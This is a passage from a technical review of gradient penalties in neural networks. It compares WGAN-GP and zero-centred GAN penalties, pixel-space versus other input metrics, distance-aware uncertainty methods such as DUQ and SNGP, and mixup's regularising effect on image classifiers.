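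| Gradient norm | Cost centred on 1: 10·(norm − 1)² | Cost centred on 0: 10·norm² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 40 | 90 |

The WGAN-GP penalty pushes the critic's slope toward 1, so it lowers a slope of 3 and raises a slope of 0.2. A constant critic, the smoothest possible function, receives a penalty of 10 at every point. The choice of 1 mostly sets the scale of the critic's output, and Progressive GAN used a target of 750.

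Gulrajani and colleagues also tried a one-sided version that penalises only slopes above 1. Across random architectures, the two-sided penalty gave the better score in 100 trials and the one-sided penalty in 77, a difference that was not statistically significant. So most of the benefit may come from limiting steep slopes, which a flatness penalty also does.

### What the 2017 experiments measured

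Gulrajani and colleagues mainly claimed that the penalty lets many different architectures train without tuning. They drew 200 random designs, varying the depth from 4 to 20 layers as well as the width, nonlinearity and normalisation, and trained each on 32 × 32 ImageNet images with both the standard GAN loss and WGAN-GP. They counted a run as successful if its Inception score passed a threshold. This score comes from a fixed classifier trained on ImageNet and is high when the classifier confidently assigns each generated image to a class and the images cover many classes.

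| Score needed | Designs that succeeded with the standard GAN loss (of 200) | Designs that succeeded with WGAN-GP (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 111 | 198 |
| 5.0 | 42 | 189 |
| 7.0 | 6 | 109 |

In a second test, on photographs of bedrooms, WGAN-GP was the only one of four methods that trained every architecture, including a 101-layer residual network, with a single set of hyperparameters.

The gain in image quality was smaller. On CIFAR-10, WGAN-GP reached an Inception score of 7.86 without class labels, compared with 7.72 for the best earlier method. With labels it reached 8.42, below another method's 8.59. Gulrajani and colleagues report that its samples were about as good as those of a standard GAN with an equivalent architecture. Stable training helped by letting them search a wider range of architectures.

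None of these experiments measures a classifier's test accuracy. The closest is a test of whether the critic overfits. When Gulrajani and colleagues trained large Wasserstein GANs on only 1,000 MNIST digits, the critic's loss on those digits diverged from its loss on held-out digits, whether they used weight clipping or the gradient penalty. In that test, penalising the input gradient did not stop the critic from memorising a small dataset.

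The penalty also interacts differently with activation functions in critics and classifiers, so a setup that works for a critic may not work for a classifier. On ImageNet classifiers, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues had to replace ReLU with a smooth function before a strong gradient penalty worked. Gulrajani and colleagues trained critics with ReLU without difficulty and failed with ELU, whose slope is continuous but has a kink.

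### The penalty without the Wasserstein distance

In *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017), William Fedus and colleagues found gradient penalties equally helpful in GANs with losses that do not use the Wasserstein distance. This suggests that the penalty does not work by making the critic a good estimator of that distance.

Rosca and colleagues suggest why smoothness might help regardless of the loss. When real and generated images do not overlap, the exact solution for some losses jumps from one group to the other and gives the generator no direction to follow. A smooth critic cannot represent the jump, so it forms a gentle slope between the groups that the generator can follow. Training the critic harder makes it more accurate but less smooth, which can make the generator worse.

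A large comparison by Mario Lucic and colleagues, also from 2017, further weakened the case for the Wasserstein loss. They trained seven kinds of GAN on four image datasets, with 100 random hyperparameter settings for each kind. No loss was consistently best, and with the right settings the original GAN came close to WGAN-GP or beat it. This is compatible with the results on random architectures, where each method ran at its recommended settings. The penalty makes good results easier to find, but a GAN can reach similar results without it.

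### Moving the target from 1 to 0

A slope of 1 becomes a problem at the end of training. Once the generator matches the data distribution exactly, the critic should be flat so that its gradient doesn't push the generator away. But the WGAN-GP penalty still drives the critic's slope toward 1.

In one dimension, suppose the real data is at 0, the generator outputs θ, and the critic is D(x) = ψx. Training should end at θ = 0 and ψ = 0. But a penalty of (|ψ| − 1)² pushes ψ towards 1 or −1, so the generator follows the slope away from 0. The critic's slope then reverses, and the generator comes back and overshoots 0, repeatedly. A penalty of ψ² instead shrinks the slope towards 0, which lets both networks settle. Lars Mescheder and colleagues showed in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) that training with the one-centred penalty need not converge, while training with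 a zero-centred penalty does converge once the two networks are close enough to the solution.

*Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh, 2019) studies how well the discriminator generalises. A finite set of real images and a finite set of generated ones almost never share an image, even if the generator is perfect, so a powerful discriminator can separate them completely by memorising which is which. The closer a generated image gets to a real one, the steeper the discriminator must become to keep their scores apart. For example, a score difference of 0.5 over a distance of 0.01 requires a slope of at least 50 somewhere between them. This resembles the staircase that Varga and colleagues worried about, and here the training objective rewards it.

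Thanh-Tung and colleagues argue that the WGAN-GP penalty keeps the discriminator's gradient from exploding but does not make the discriminator generalise or guarantee convergence. The penalty of Mescheder and colleagues, which acts only at the real and generated images, guarantees convergence but does not prevent exploding gradients or make the discriminator generalise. Thanh-Tung and colleagues propose combining the two ideas in a penalty that pushes the size of the gradient toward zero along paths between generated and real images.

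Zero-centred penalties are still in use. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) introduces R3GAN, a GAN built around two of them. R1 penalises the squared gradient norm of the discriminator on real images, and R2 does the same on generated ones. R3GAN's loss also scores each generated image relative to a real one, which discourages mode collapse.

They tested the parts on StackedMNIST, a dataset with 1,000 kinds of digit image. Training with R1 alone diverged early at every penalty weight from 0.1 to 100, and the discriminator's gradient on generated images exploded. With both penalties, training was stable, and the generator reproduced 693 of the 1,000 kinds with the standard loss and all 1,000 with the relative loss. R1 alone meets the conditions of the convergence guarantee, but that was not enough when training started far from the solution. Penalising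 the gradient at both real and generated images was enough in practice, though Thanh-Tung and colleagues' analysis does not guarantee that this prevents steep slopes between them.

On CIFAR-10 with class labels, R3GAN reached a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 1.96, against 2.42 for StyleGAN2 with data augmentation. FID compares a pretrained network's hidden representations of real and generated images, and lower is better. The penalties explain only part of results like this. On a dataset of faces, Huang and colleagues reduced StyleGAN2 to a basic network with an FID of 12.46. Their new loss and penalties lowered this to 11.65, and modernising the architecture lowered it to 7.05. They argue that the stable loss made the newer architecture trainable.

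*Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) uses the same recipe for a GAN baseline, with both R1 and R2 and a penalty weight that falls from 0.05 to 0.005 during training.

These penalties still measure slope per unit of Euclidean pixel distance. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, for the original GAN loss, R1 and R2 act approximately like adding Gaussian noise to the real and generated images, equally in every pixel direction. The 2017 reply's claim that pixel-space penalties succeed in GANs has therefore held up. They succeed largely because they keep two competing networks from destabilising each other, a problem that a classifier trained alone does not have.

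### When a GAN takes pixel distance literally

Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, tested whether the WGAN-GP critic measures the Wasserstein distance. They fixed two sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, computed the exact distance between them (41.21), and trained a critic on them for 300,000 steps, whereas ordinary training allows ten or fewer before the generator changes. After they corrected for the critic's steepest slope, its estimate was about a tenth of the true distance. Even on a two-dimensional toy dataset, the true distance ended up almost seven times the estimate.

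A GAN that uses a formula called the c-transform estimated the distance between batches of images much more accurately than WGAN-GP. But on a dataset of celebrity faces, it produced blurry images, while WGAN-GP produced realistic ones.

Part of the reason is that a batch is a poor sample. By extrapolation, estimating the distance between two simple 20-dimensional distributions to within 0.1 would take more than 10²⁰ samples. But the blur remained with a related distance that needs far fewer samples, and also when an exact calculation replaced the critic.

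They attribute the problem to pixel distance. The Wasserstein distance between two batches is the sum of the pixel distances between images after the best possible matching. By this measure, a batch of only copies of the average face was closer to a batch of real faces than a second batch of real faces was. A generator that minimised this distance exactly would learn to produce blurry averages.

This reverses the meaning of the 2017 example. Stanczuk and colleagues argue that the Wasserstein GAN succeeds because it uses pixel distance only loosely, to limit the slope of a convolutional network, while the network's layers determine which images count as similar. The results were bad when pixel distance determined them.

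In *Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) also used the c-transform, but they reported both an accurate estimate of the Wasserstein distance and competitive images on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. These images are small, and Stanczuk and colleagues' blurry samples were faces, so the two results may be compatible. It is still unclear whether estimating the distance accurately causes the blur.

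### Replacing pixel distance with other norms

Adler and Lunz (2018) tested the importance of the input metric more directly in *Banach Wasserstein GAN* by changing the metric and keeping the rest of the method. They observed that every earlier implementation of the Wasserstein GAN had used Euclidean distance, and that the theory allows any norm, meaning any consistent measure of a vector's length.

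Changing the norm on images requires a matching change in the norm on gradients. The slope of the critic is the largest change in its score per unit of distance. If ‖δ‖ is the new length of a small change δ to the image, the slope is the maximum of (∇D · δ)/‖δ‖ over all δ. This maximum is called the dual norm of the gradient. The penalty becomes

λ · E[(‖∇D(x̂)‖* / γ − 1)²],

where ‖·‖* is the dual norm and γ is the target slope. For Euclidean distance the dual norm is again Euclidean, which gives back the penalty of Gulrajani and colleagues when γ = 1.

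Adler and Lunz tried two families of norms. The L^p norm raises each pixel difference to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. Its dual is the L^q norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. A high p makes the largest differences dominate. Under Euclidean distance (p = 2), changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by one unit moves the image 55 times as far as changing a single value by the same amount. With p = 10, it moves the image only 2.2 times as far.

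The second family, Sobolev norms, splits the difference between two images into coarse and fine patterns, with weights set by a number s. A positive s emphasises edges and fine detail, a negative s emphasises the overall layout, and s = 0 gives Euclidean distance. With s = −1.5 and the scaling that Adler and Lunz used, the finest patterns count about a twelfth as much as a uniform change in brightness. This distance is less sensitive to small shifts than Euclidean distance, because moving an image slightly changes mostly its fine patterns.

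They kept the architecture of Gulrajani and colleagues and trained on CIFAR-10. Inception scores without class labels were:

| Method | Distance between images | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP, as published | Euclidean | 7.86 |
| Banach Wasserstein GAN | Sobolev, s = −1.5 | 8.26 |
| Banach Wasserstein GAN | L^p, p = 10 | 8.31 |
| Progressive GAN | Euclidean | 8.80 |

On CIFAR-10, large p and negative s improved both the Inception score and FID, so the input metric matters. The size of its effect is harder to judge because Adler and Lunz also introduced a new rule for choosing λ and γ. The rule sets both to about 27 under Euclidean distance, and their own Euclidean run slightly beat the published WGAN-GP score with the same architecture, so some of the 0.45-point gain in Inception score comes from the rule. Progressive GAN, which trains on small images first and then on larger ones,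 gained twice as much while keeping Euclidean distance.

The best norm also changed with the data. On 64 × 64 celebrity faces, *Banach Wasserstein GAN* reports the best Sobolev results for s between −1 and 0. It also reports unstable training at p = 10, the setting that had performed best on CIFAR-10.

Jolicoeur-Martineau and Mitliagkas treat the critic as a classifier that separates real from generated images with a large margin, where the margin is the distance from an example to the decision boundary. In their framework, penalizing the largest single entry of the gradient corresponds to measuring image distance by the sum of absolute pixel differences (p = 1). Combined with a hinge loss, this penalty generally gave images as good as or better than those from the Euclidean version (p = 2). Adler and Lunz, by contrast, got their best CIFAR-10 score at p = 10. The two GANs also use different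 losses, but if p = 1 and p = 10 can both match or beat p = 2, neither result shows which distance is right for images.

Jolicoeur-Martineau and Mitliagkas also ran the one experiment in this literature that resembles ordinary classification. They trained a classifier with cross-entropy to tell a two-dimensional spiral from an enlarged copy of it. Gradient penalties generally made its average margin two to three times larger, but they did not report whether accuracy improved.

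Adler and Lunz tested only norms that are fixed formulas applied to pixel values, so their experiment compares input metrics with one another and not with a latent-space metric. They also considered a penalty that would accept any distance d, including a learned one, by pushing the ratio |D(x) − D(y)| / d(x, y) towards 1 for pairs of images. They expected it to work worse than a gradient penalty, because each pair constrains the slope only along the line between its two images, while a gradient penalty constrains it in every direction at once. Stanczuk and colleagues proposed measuring distance between the hidden representations of a pretrained image classifier, but left the experiment for future work.

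## The GAN penalty reused in a classifier to estimate uncertainty

If a network trained only on cats and dogs receives a photograph of a mouse, softmax still divides the probability between "cat" and "dog", and the network may label the mouse a cat with high confidence. In 2020 a group at Oxford tried to build a classifier that detects such out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike its training data. They used the two-sided gradient penalty from WGAN-GP to shape the classifier's hidden representations, but still computed the gradient with respect to the pixels.

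### Feature collapse

A classifier needs to keep only the information that separates its classes, so it can treat an unfamiliar input like a familiar one. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two input numbers, x₁ and x₂, that both usually lie within a few units of zero. The label depends only on the sign of x₁, apart from a little noise. The most accurate classifier ignores x₂, so it treats (1, 1000) exactly like (1, 0), although the training data contained nothing like (1, 1000).

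Feature collapse occurs when a classifier gives clearly different inputs nearly the same hidden representation. If a mouse gets nearly the same representation as the cats, no later calculation on that representation can tell them apart. Accuracy on ordinary test images does not reveal the problem, and discarding an input feature x₂ may even raise it. Whether the classifier should be sensitive to x₂ depends on what x₂ measures. An extreme medical reading should be flagged, but the temperature on a distant planet should not.

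### Centroids, scores and a two-sided penalty

Their method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), replaces softmax with distances in latent space. A feature extractor f turns the image x into a hidden representation, which has 512 numbers in the CIFAR-10 experiments. For each class c, a matrix W_c turns this representation into another vector. DUQ compares that vector with the class's centroid e_c, a running average of the vectors that training images of the class have produced. The score for the class is

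K_c = exp(−d_c² / 2σ²),

where d_c is the root-mean-square difference between W_c f(x) and e_c, and σ is a length scale, 0.1 in the image experiments. The score is 1 at the centroid and falls towards 0 away from it. DUQ predicts the class with the highest score and uses that score as its certainty. The scores do not have to add up to one, so they can all be low for a mouse.

The training loss pulls images towards the centroid of their own class and pushes them away from the others. It does not stop unfamiliar images from landing on a centroid too. To discourage this, van Amersfoort and colleagues added the term

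λ · (‖∇ₓ Σ K_c‖² − 1)²,

which takes the derivative of the summed scores with respect to the pixels. Apart from squaring the norm, this is the WGAN-GP penalty, applied at the training images.

The property they wanted is a two-sided, or bi-Lipschitz, inequality on the map h from images to hidden representations:

L₁‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(y)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − y‖, with L₁ > 0.

The upper bound is the usual Lipschitz limit on how fast the representation can change. A constant function satisfies it, even though it maps every input to the same point. The lower bound rules out constant functions by requiring different images to stay some distance apart in latent space.

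The penalty encourages sensitivity to changes in the input but does not guarantee it. If the summed score rose one for one with a single pixel value of a CIFAR image and did not depend on the other 3,071 values, the gradient would have length 1 and the penalty would be zero. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty has no effect on directions perpendicular to the gradient, and they call their explanation of why it works "speculative".

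The penalty also conflicts with the classification loss. An image exactly on its centroid has the maximum score, but the slope is zero there, so the penalty is the full λ. The conflict can be mild, however. With σ = 0.1, the slope at a score of 0.99 is about 1.4 per unit of d_c, so the gradient reaches 1 if d_c changes by about 0.7 per unit of pixel distance.

Penalising the Jacobian of the feature vector f(x) would be more direct. They tried this with random projections, the shortcut that SpectReg uses. It worked on two moons but not on larger datasets, which they attributed to noise in the estimates.

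### Detecting unfamiliar images

To test DUQ, they trained it on one dataset and checked whether its uncertainty separated that dataset's test images from those of another. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random image from the other dataset gets a higher uncertainty than a random test image from the training dataset. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The strongest general-purpose baseline was a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting weights.

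| Method | Trained on FashionMNIST, tested against MNIST | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested against SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| One softmax network | 0.843 | 0.906 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.861 | 0.933 |
| DUQ without the penalty | 0.948 | 0.861 |
| DUQ with the penalty | 0.955 | 0.927 |

On FashionMNIST, nearly all the gain comes from the centroids. The penalty adds 0.007, about one standard deviation between runs, and at ten times the best weight the score is 0.932, worse than with no penalty. On CIFAR-10, the centroids alone do worse than softmax, and the penalty adds 0.066. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-10's classes are more varied, which makes the network more likely to collapse different images onto one centroid.

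The evidence that the lower side of the penalty matters comes from the two moons dataset. With the two-sided penalty, DUQ's certainty was high near the training points and low elsewhere. With a one-sided penalty, which only limits steep slopes, it was also high in regions far from the data, much as it was with no penalty. The paper reports no one-sided result on images. Two moons has two input dimensions, so a gradient of length 1 leaves one perpendicular direction free to collapse, whereas with a CIFAR image it leaves 3,071.

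The penalty lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.2% to 93.2% and raised the time for one pass through the training data from 27 to 103 seconds. A softmax network took 21 seconds and the ensemble of five took 105. DUQ therefore takes about as long to train as the ensemble, but it classifies new images about four times faster.

### Distance-preserving layers

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) builds the two-sided inequality into the layers. Its method, SNGP, relies on residual blocks, whose output is x + g(x). If g has a Lipschitz constant α below 1, adding g(x) changes the distance between two points by at most α times that distance, so each block multiplies the distance by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. Over n blocks, the bounds are (1 − α)ⁿ and (1 + α)ⁿ.

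To keep α small, SNGP uses spectral normalisation, which scales down any weight matrix whose spectral norm exceeds a limit c. This needs no second backward pass, and the resulting bounds on distance hold for every direction and every pair of inputs. But the bounds are loose. With 11 blocks and α = 0.5, they allow a distance to shrink to 0.0005 of its original size or grow to about 86 times that size.

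SNGP also replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows as an input's hidden representation gets farther from those of the training data. Liu and colleagues tested the two changes separately and together on CIFAR-10. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy on artificially corrupted images. The last column is the area under the precision–recall curve when uncertainty is used to separate CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images. A score of 1 is perfect.

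| Method | Clean accuracy | Calibration error, corrupted images | Detection of CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax network | 96.0% | 0.153 | 0.835 |
| DUQ | 94.7% | 0.183 | 0.854 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 96.0% | 0.178 | 0.859 |
| Gaussian process only | 95.9% | 0.175 | 0.887 |
| SNGP (both) | 95.9% | 0.090 | 0.905 |
| Ensemble of ten | 96.6% | 0.087 | 0.888 |

Each change alone made calibration on corrupted images slightly worse than softmax, but the two together nearly halved the calibration error. This supports the idea that distance in latent space is useful only when the network both preserves it and uses it in the output.

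*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which shares several authors with DUQ, also uses spectral normalisation. It explains why training a Gaussian process together with its feature extractor encourages collapse. The training objective contains the determinant of a matrix of similarities between training points, and the network can lower this determinant by bunching hidden representations together. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the paper's model, DUE, reached an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.876 for a version without the two-sided constraint. However, the unconstrained version used VGG-19, which has no residual connections, so the comparison changes the architecture as well as the constraint. A plain softmax network with DUE's architecture scored 0.932, and DUQ scored 0.940 at 3.5 times the running time.

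The theoretical guarantee does not cover DUE either. The lower bound requires α below 1, but DUE sets the spectral limit to 3, the lowest value that did not noticeably hurt accuracy. The layers that shrink the image also break the inequality.

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) simplified the approach further by training an ordinary softmax network with residual connections and spectral normalisation, then fitting a Gaussian distribution to each class's hidden representations. This method, DDU, detected unfamiliar images better than both DUQ and SNGP, which suggests that DUQ's centroids and special loss were not essential.

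### A less favourable evaluation

A useful uncertainty estimate should rise on unfamiliar datasets, and also when the classifier is likely to be wrong on a blurred or noisy version of a familiar image. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu et al., 2021) tested the second case on corrupted CIFAR-10 images by measuring how well each method's uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.850 for an ensemble, 0.833 for SNGP, 0.782 for plain softmax, 0.773 for DUQ and 0.673 for DDU. DDU may have scored low partly because it measures how unusual a hidden representation is, and an unusual image can still be easy to classify.

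Postels and colleagues also varied the strength of each method's regularisation on MNIST and tested on rotated digits. For DUQ, a stronger penalty was associated with worse uncertainty estimates (a correlation of −0.83). The only method that clearly benefited from stronger regularisation trains the network to reconstruct the image from its hidden representation rather than to preserve distances. They suggest that the distance-based methods suffer because Euclidean distance between images means little.

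DUQ was also hard to train on datasets with more classes. Postels and colleagues could not get it to converge on CIFAR-100, which they blamed on noisy centroids. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports similar trouble on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet but suggests that the gradient penalty may be the cause, and replacing it with spectral normalisation helped. Liu and colleagues trained DUQ on CIFAR-100, but it detected SVHN images no better than softmax did (0.878 against 0.882).

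### Which differences the lower bound preserves

Liu and colleagues argue that the two-sided inequality preserves meaningful distance rather than pixel distance. They say the upper bound keeps the representation from being too sensitive to meaningless pixel changes, while the lower bound keeps it sensitive to meaningful ones. But spectral normalisation controls Euclidean distance, so two changes of equal pixel size get the same bounds even if only one of them alters the class.

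The lower bound requires the representation to change when the 7 from the opening section is shifted, even though the shift does not matter, and it requires a smaller change for the stroke that turns a 1 into a 7. In practice, the bounds above are loose enough for training to correct this.

The network's architecture may also change which distance it preserves. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) proves, under mild assumptions, that residual networks approximately preserve distances between the low-frequency parts (coarse patterns) of images. The result seems to hold on natural images even with a spectral limit above 1. Distance between coarse patterns resembles the Sobolev norms with negative s that improved Adler and Lunz's GAN, but a classifier that relies on it could miss an unfamiliar object that differs from a familiar one only in fine detail.

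More recent work confirms that the bounds need careful tuning. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) varied both bounds in a probabilistic model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against CIFAR-100. Overly tight bounds hurt predictions and uncertainty estimates. Increasing the regulariser's weight to about 0.5 improved calibration, but accuracy fell slightly beyond that. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, includes both DUQ and DDU, so the approach remains in use as a baseline. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) repeats the warning by Postels and colleagues that reliability depends on architecture and training choices.

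In *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025) avoid the pixel-based constraint by searching a trained classifier for an inner layer that has not yet collapsed. For each layer, they divide the spread of hidden representations within classes by the total spread, and treat a ratio below 0.2 as collapse. Among the remaining layers, they pick the one where assigning each image to the nearest class average gives the highest accuracy. They then fit a probabilistic model to that layer's activations.

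Without any retraining, this matched or beat methods that retrain with spectral normalisation. It also let VGG16, which has no residual connections, match a residual network trained with spectral normalisation. Good detection in these tests therefore did not require the lower bound in pixel distance. However, the selection rule measures only the spread of familiar images, so it could choose a layer that keeps different cats apart but places a mouse among them.

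## Mixup on inputs: what it penalises and what it gains

Mixup, the other example Varga and colleagues gave in 2017, trains a classifier on blends of its training images. It supports their reply better than the Wasserstein GAN penalty does, because its inventors tested it on the problem in dispute, the accuracy of image classifiers on new images.

### The algorithm

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, change an ordinary training step in a few lines of code. They take a batch of images, shuffle a copy of it so that each image gets a random partner, and draw a weight λ between 0 and 1 from a Beta(α, α) distribution. Each image x_i with label y_i is then blended with its partner:

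x̃ = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j

ỹ = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j

The labels are vectors with 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The network trains on the blends in the usual way.

The setting α controls how strongly mixup blends two images. With α = 1, every weight λ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. As α approaches 0, λ is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so mixup approaches ordinary training. With α = 0.2, one of the two images gets more than 95% of the weight in about 58% of draws.

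Suppose mixup blends a cat picture and a dog picture with λ = 0.7. A pixel with value 200 in the cat picture and 100 in the dog picture gets the value 170, and the label becomes 0.7 cat, 0.3 dog. If the network puts 90% on "cat" and 10% on "dog", its loss is 0.76. If it puts 70% on "cat" and 30% on "dog", its loss is 0.61, the lowest possible. A network therefore can't keep lowering its mixup loss by growing more confident.

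Averaging two images costs almost nothing, and mixup avoids the second backward pass that makes gradient penalties slow.

### Training on a neighbourhood

Ordinary training, which statisticians call empirical risk minimisation, lowers the average loss at the training points without directly constraining the function elsewhere. Vicinal risk minimisation, which Olivier Chapelle and colleagues proposed in 2000, lowers the average loss over a neighbourhood of each training point. They defined the neighbourhood by adding random noise to each point without changing its label. Flipping or slightly rotating a photograph also defines a neighbourhood, but someone has to know which changes preserve the class.

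In mixup, the neighbourhood of an image is the set of straight lines from it to the other training images, and the label changes at a constant rate along each line. Mixup requires no knowledge of images, so Zhang, Cisse and colleagues could also apply it to speech spectrograms and tables of numbers.

Mixup also trains the network between the training images, where a gradient penalty at the images has no direct effect. A staircase function, flat at each image and steep in between, would have a high mixup loss. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with mixup and one without, at points between random pairs of training images. The mixup network had smaller input gradients there and less often predicted a class that belonged to neither image.

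### Expanding the mixup loss

*How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) showed that mixup is approximately ordinary training plus a set of penalties. The simplest case has two classes and a network with one logit f(x). Let p be the predicted probability of class 1, and let the label y be 0 or 1.

The first step removes the mixed labels. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the loss on a blend is λ times the loss with label y_i plus (1 − λ) times the loss with label y_j. Over all pairs, this has the same average as a loss in which every image keeps its own label but moves a random fraction a of the way towards another training image:

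x_i + a·d, with d = x_j − x_i.

With α = 1, a averages 1/3 and a² averages 1/6.

The second step replaces the loss by its second-order Taylor series in a. Averaged over the training images, this gives

mixup loss ≈ ordinary loss
+ E[a] · (p − y) · ∇f·E[d]
+ ½E[a²] · p(1 − p) · E[(∇f·d)²]
+ ½E[a²] · (p − y) · E[dᵀ∇²f d].

Here ∇f is the gradient of the logit with respect to the pixels, ∇²f is the matrix of its second derivatives, and E[d] is the average difference between the image and the other training images. The first added term depends on the logit's slope towards the average image, the second is a gradient penalty, and the third depends on the logit's curvature.

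This gradient penalty shrinks as the network grows more confident, but more slowly than the penalty on the loss gradient. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the factor p(1 − p) becomes about 25 times smaller, while the loss-gradient penalty becomes 2,500 times smaller.

### A metric shaped by the data

The gradient penalty in this expansion contains E[(∇f·d)²], so a steep slope makes the penalty large only in directions along which training images differ.

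Suppose an image has two pixel values. The squared differences between training images average 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, and the two differences are uncorrelated. If the gradient is (1, 3), a penalty that weights both axes equally is 1² + 3² = 10, and one that weights them by these averages is 1 × 1² + 0.01 × 3² = 1.09. If the gradient is (3, 1), the first penalty is still 10, but the second is 9.01.

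For linear models, Zhang, Deng and colleagues used this weighting to prove a bound on the generalisation gap. The bound grows with the square root of the number of independent directions in which the data vary, while the corresponding bound for weight decay grows with the square root of the number of pixel values. If CIFAR images, which have 3,072 pixel values, varied in only 100 independent directions, the mixup bound would be about 5.5 times smaller for the same size of penalty.

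A metric based on how the data varies can still be a poor guide to what matters for the class. Photographs differ mostly in coarse patterns such as brightness and layout, so mixup penalises sensitivity to those heavily and sensitivity to fine texture very little. The Sobolev norms that worked best in Adler and Lunz's GAN on CIFAR-10 instead penalised sensitivity to fine patterns more heavily than sensitivity to coarse ones.

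The way images are mixed determines how the gradient term weights each pair of pixels. Park, Yun and Chun (2022), in *A Unified Analysis of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation*, extended the expansion to other methods, including CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to area. Mixup gives every pair the same coefficient, while CutMix gives larger coefficients to pixels that are close together. Park and colleagues also proved that almost any set of coefficients corresponds to some mixing rule, although the rule may need weights outside the range from 0 to 1. Choosing a mixing rule is therefore close to choosing a metric on images, and they conclude that no rule is best for every dataset.

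### The effect of the mixed labels

Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, expanded the same loss around different points, which makes the role of the labels easier to see. They order the images in each pair so that the first always has the larger weight, between ½ and 1. Mixup then shrinks every image and label towards the dataset average and adds random noise to both, with the noise correlated between image and label.

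With α = 1, the larger weight averages 0.75, so the average label on CIFAR-10 has 0.775 for the right class and 0.025 for each of the others. This is label smoothing, an older regulariser that discourages overconfidence by replacing the 1 in the label with a slightly smaller number.

Because the two kinds of noise are correlated, the gradient term in this version pulls the network's Jacobian towards a generally nonzero target. With a squared-error loss, the target is roughly the slope of the best linear fit from images to labels. Like the WGAN-GP penalty, this term penalises a flat function.

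Carratino and colleagues also proved that mixup has no effect on linear regression with squared error, since a linear model already behaves linearly between data points. With cross-entropy, mixup does change a simple model. In an example from *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026), the input is −1 or 1, and the label is positive a quarter of the time at −1 and three quarters of the time at 1. Ordinary logistic regression matches these frequencies exactly, with a slope of log 3, about 1.10. At x = 0.5, it predicts a probability of 0.634, while the mixed labels there average 0.625. Mixup therefore favours a smaller slope, and the model no longer matches the frequencies at the data points.

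### Where the expansion stops being accurate

A Taylor series is reliable only for small movements, but mixup moves images a long way. With α = 1, a quarter of the movements cover more than half the distance to the other image.

The expansion around the original images also fails for very confident networks. If a network classifies every training image correctly, multiplying its logits by 100 pushes the factors (p − y) and p(1 − p) almost to zero, so every term in the approximation nearly vanishes. But the true mixup loss becomes very large, because the network assigns almost all its probability to one class even for blends that are 70% cat and 30% dog. The version by Carratino and colleagues handles this case better because it keeps the smoothed labels.

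The second derivative of a ReLU network is also zero almost everywhere, so the curvature term drops out and the formula contains only slopes at the training images. But a ReLU network still bends at the borders between its linear pieces, and the blends cross many of these borders. The formula omits this behaviour between training images, which is the main difference between mixup and a gradient penalty.

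Zhang, Deng and colleagues tested their approximation on the two-moons dataset with logistic regression and a two-layer ReLU network, and the approximate loss stayed close to the real one throughout training. Carratino and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and got similar accuracy from mixup and from their approximation, but they had to drop the curvature term because it made training unstable. Neither test used a network as large as those in mixup's main accuracy results, so the data-weighted metric explains what mixup tends to do better than it predicts the size of mixup's gains.

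### Accuracy in the 2017 experiments

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues trained three architectures on CIFAR for 200 epochs, with α = 1 and the usual flips and shifts. The table shows test error.

| Network | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, mixup | CIFAR-100, ordinary training | CIFAR-100, mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 5.6% | 4.2% | 25.6% | 21.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 3.8% | 2.7% | 19.4% | 17.5% |
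| DenseNet-BC-190 | 3.7% | 2.7% | 19.0% | 16.8% |

These gains are large compared with those from gradient penalties, which gave Varga and colleagues at most 0.43 points on the full CIFAR-10 training set.

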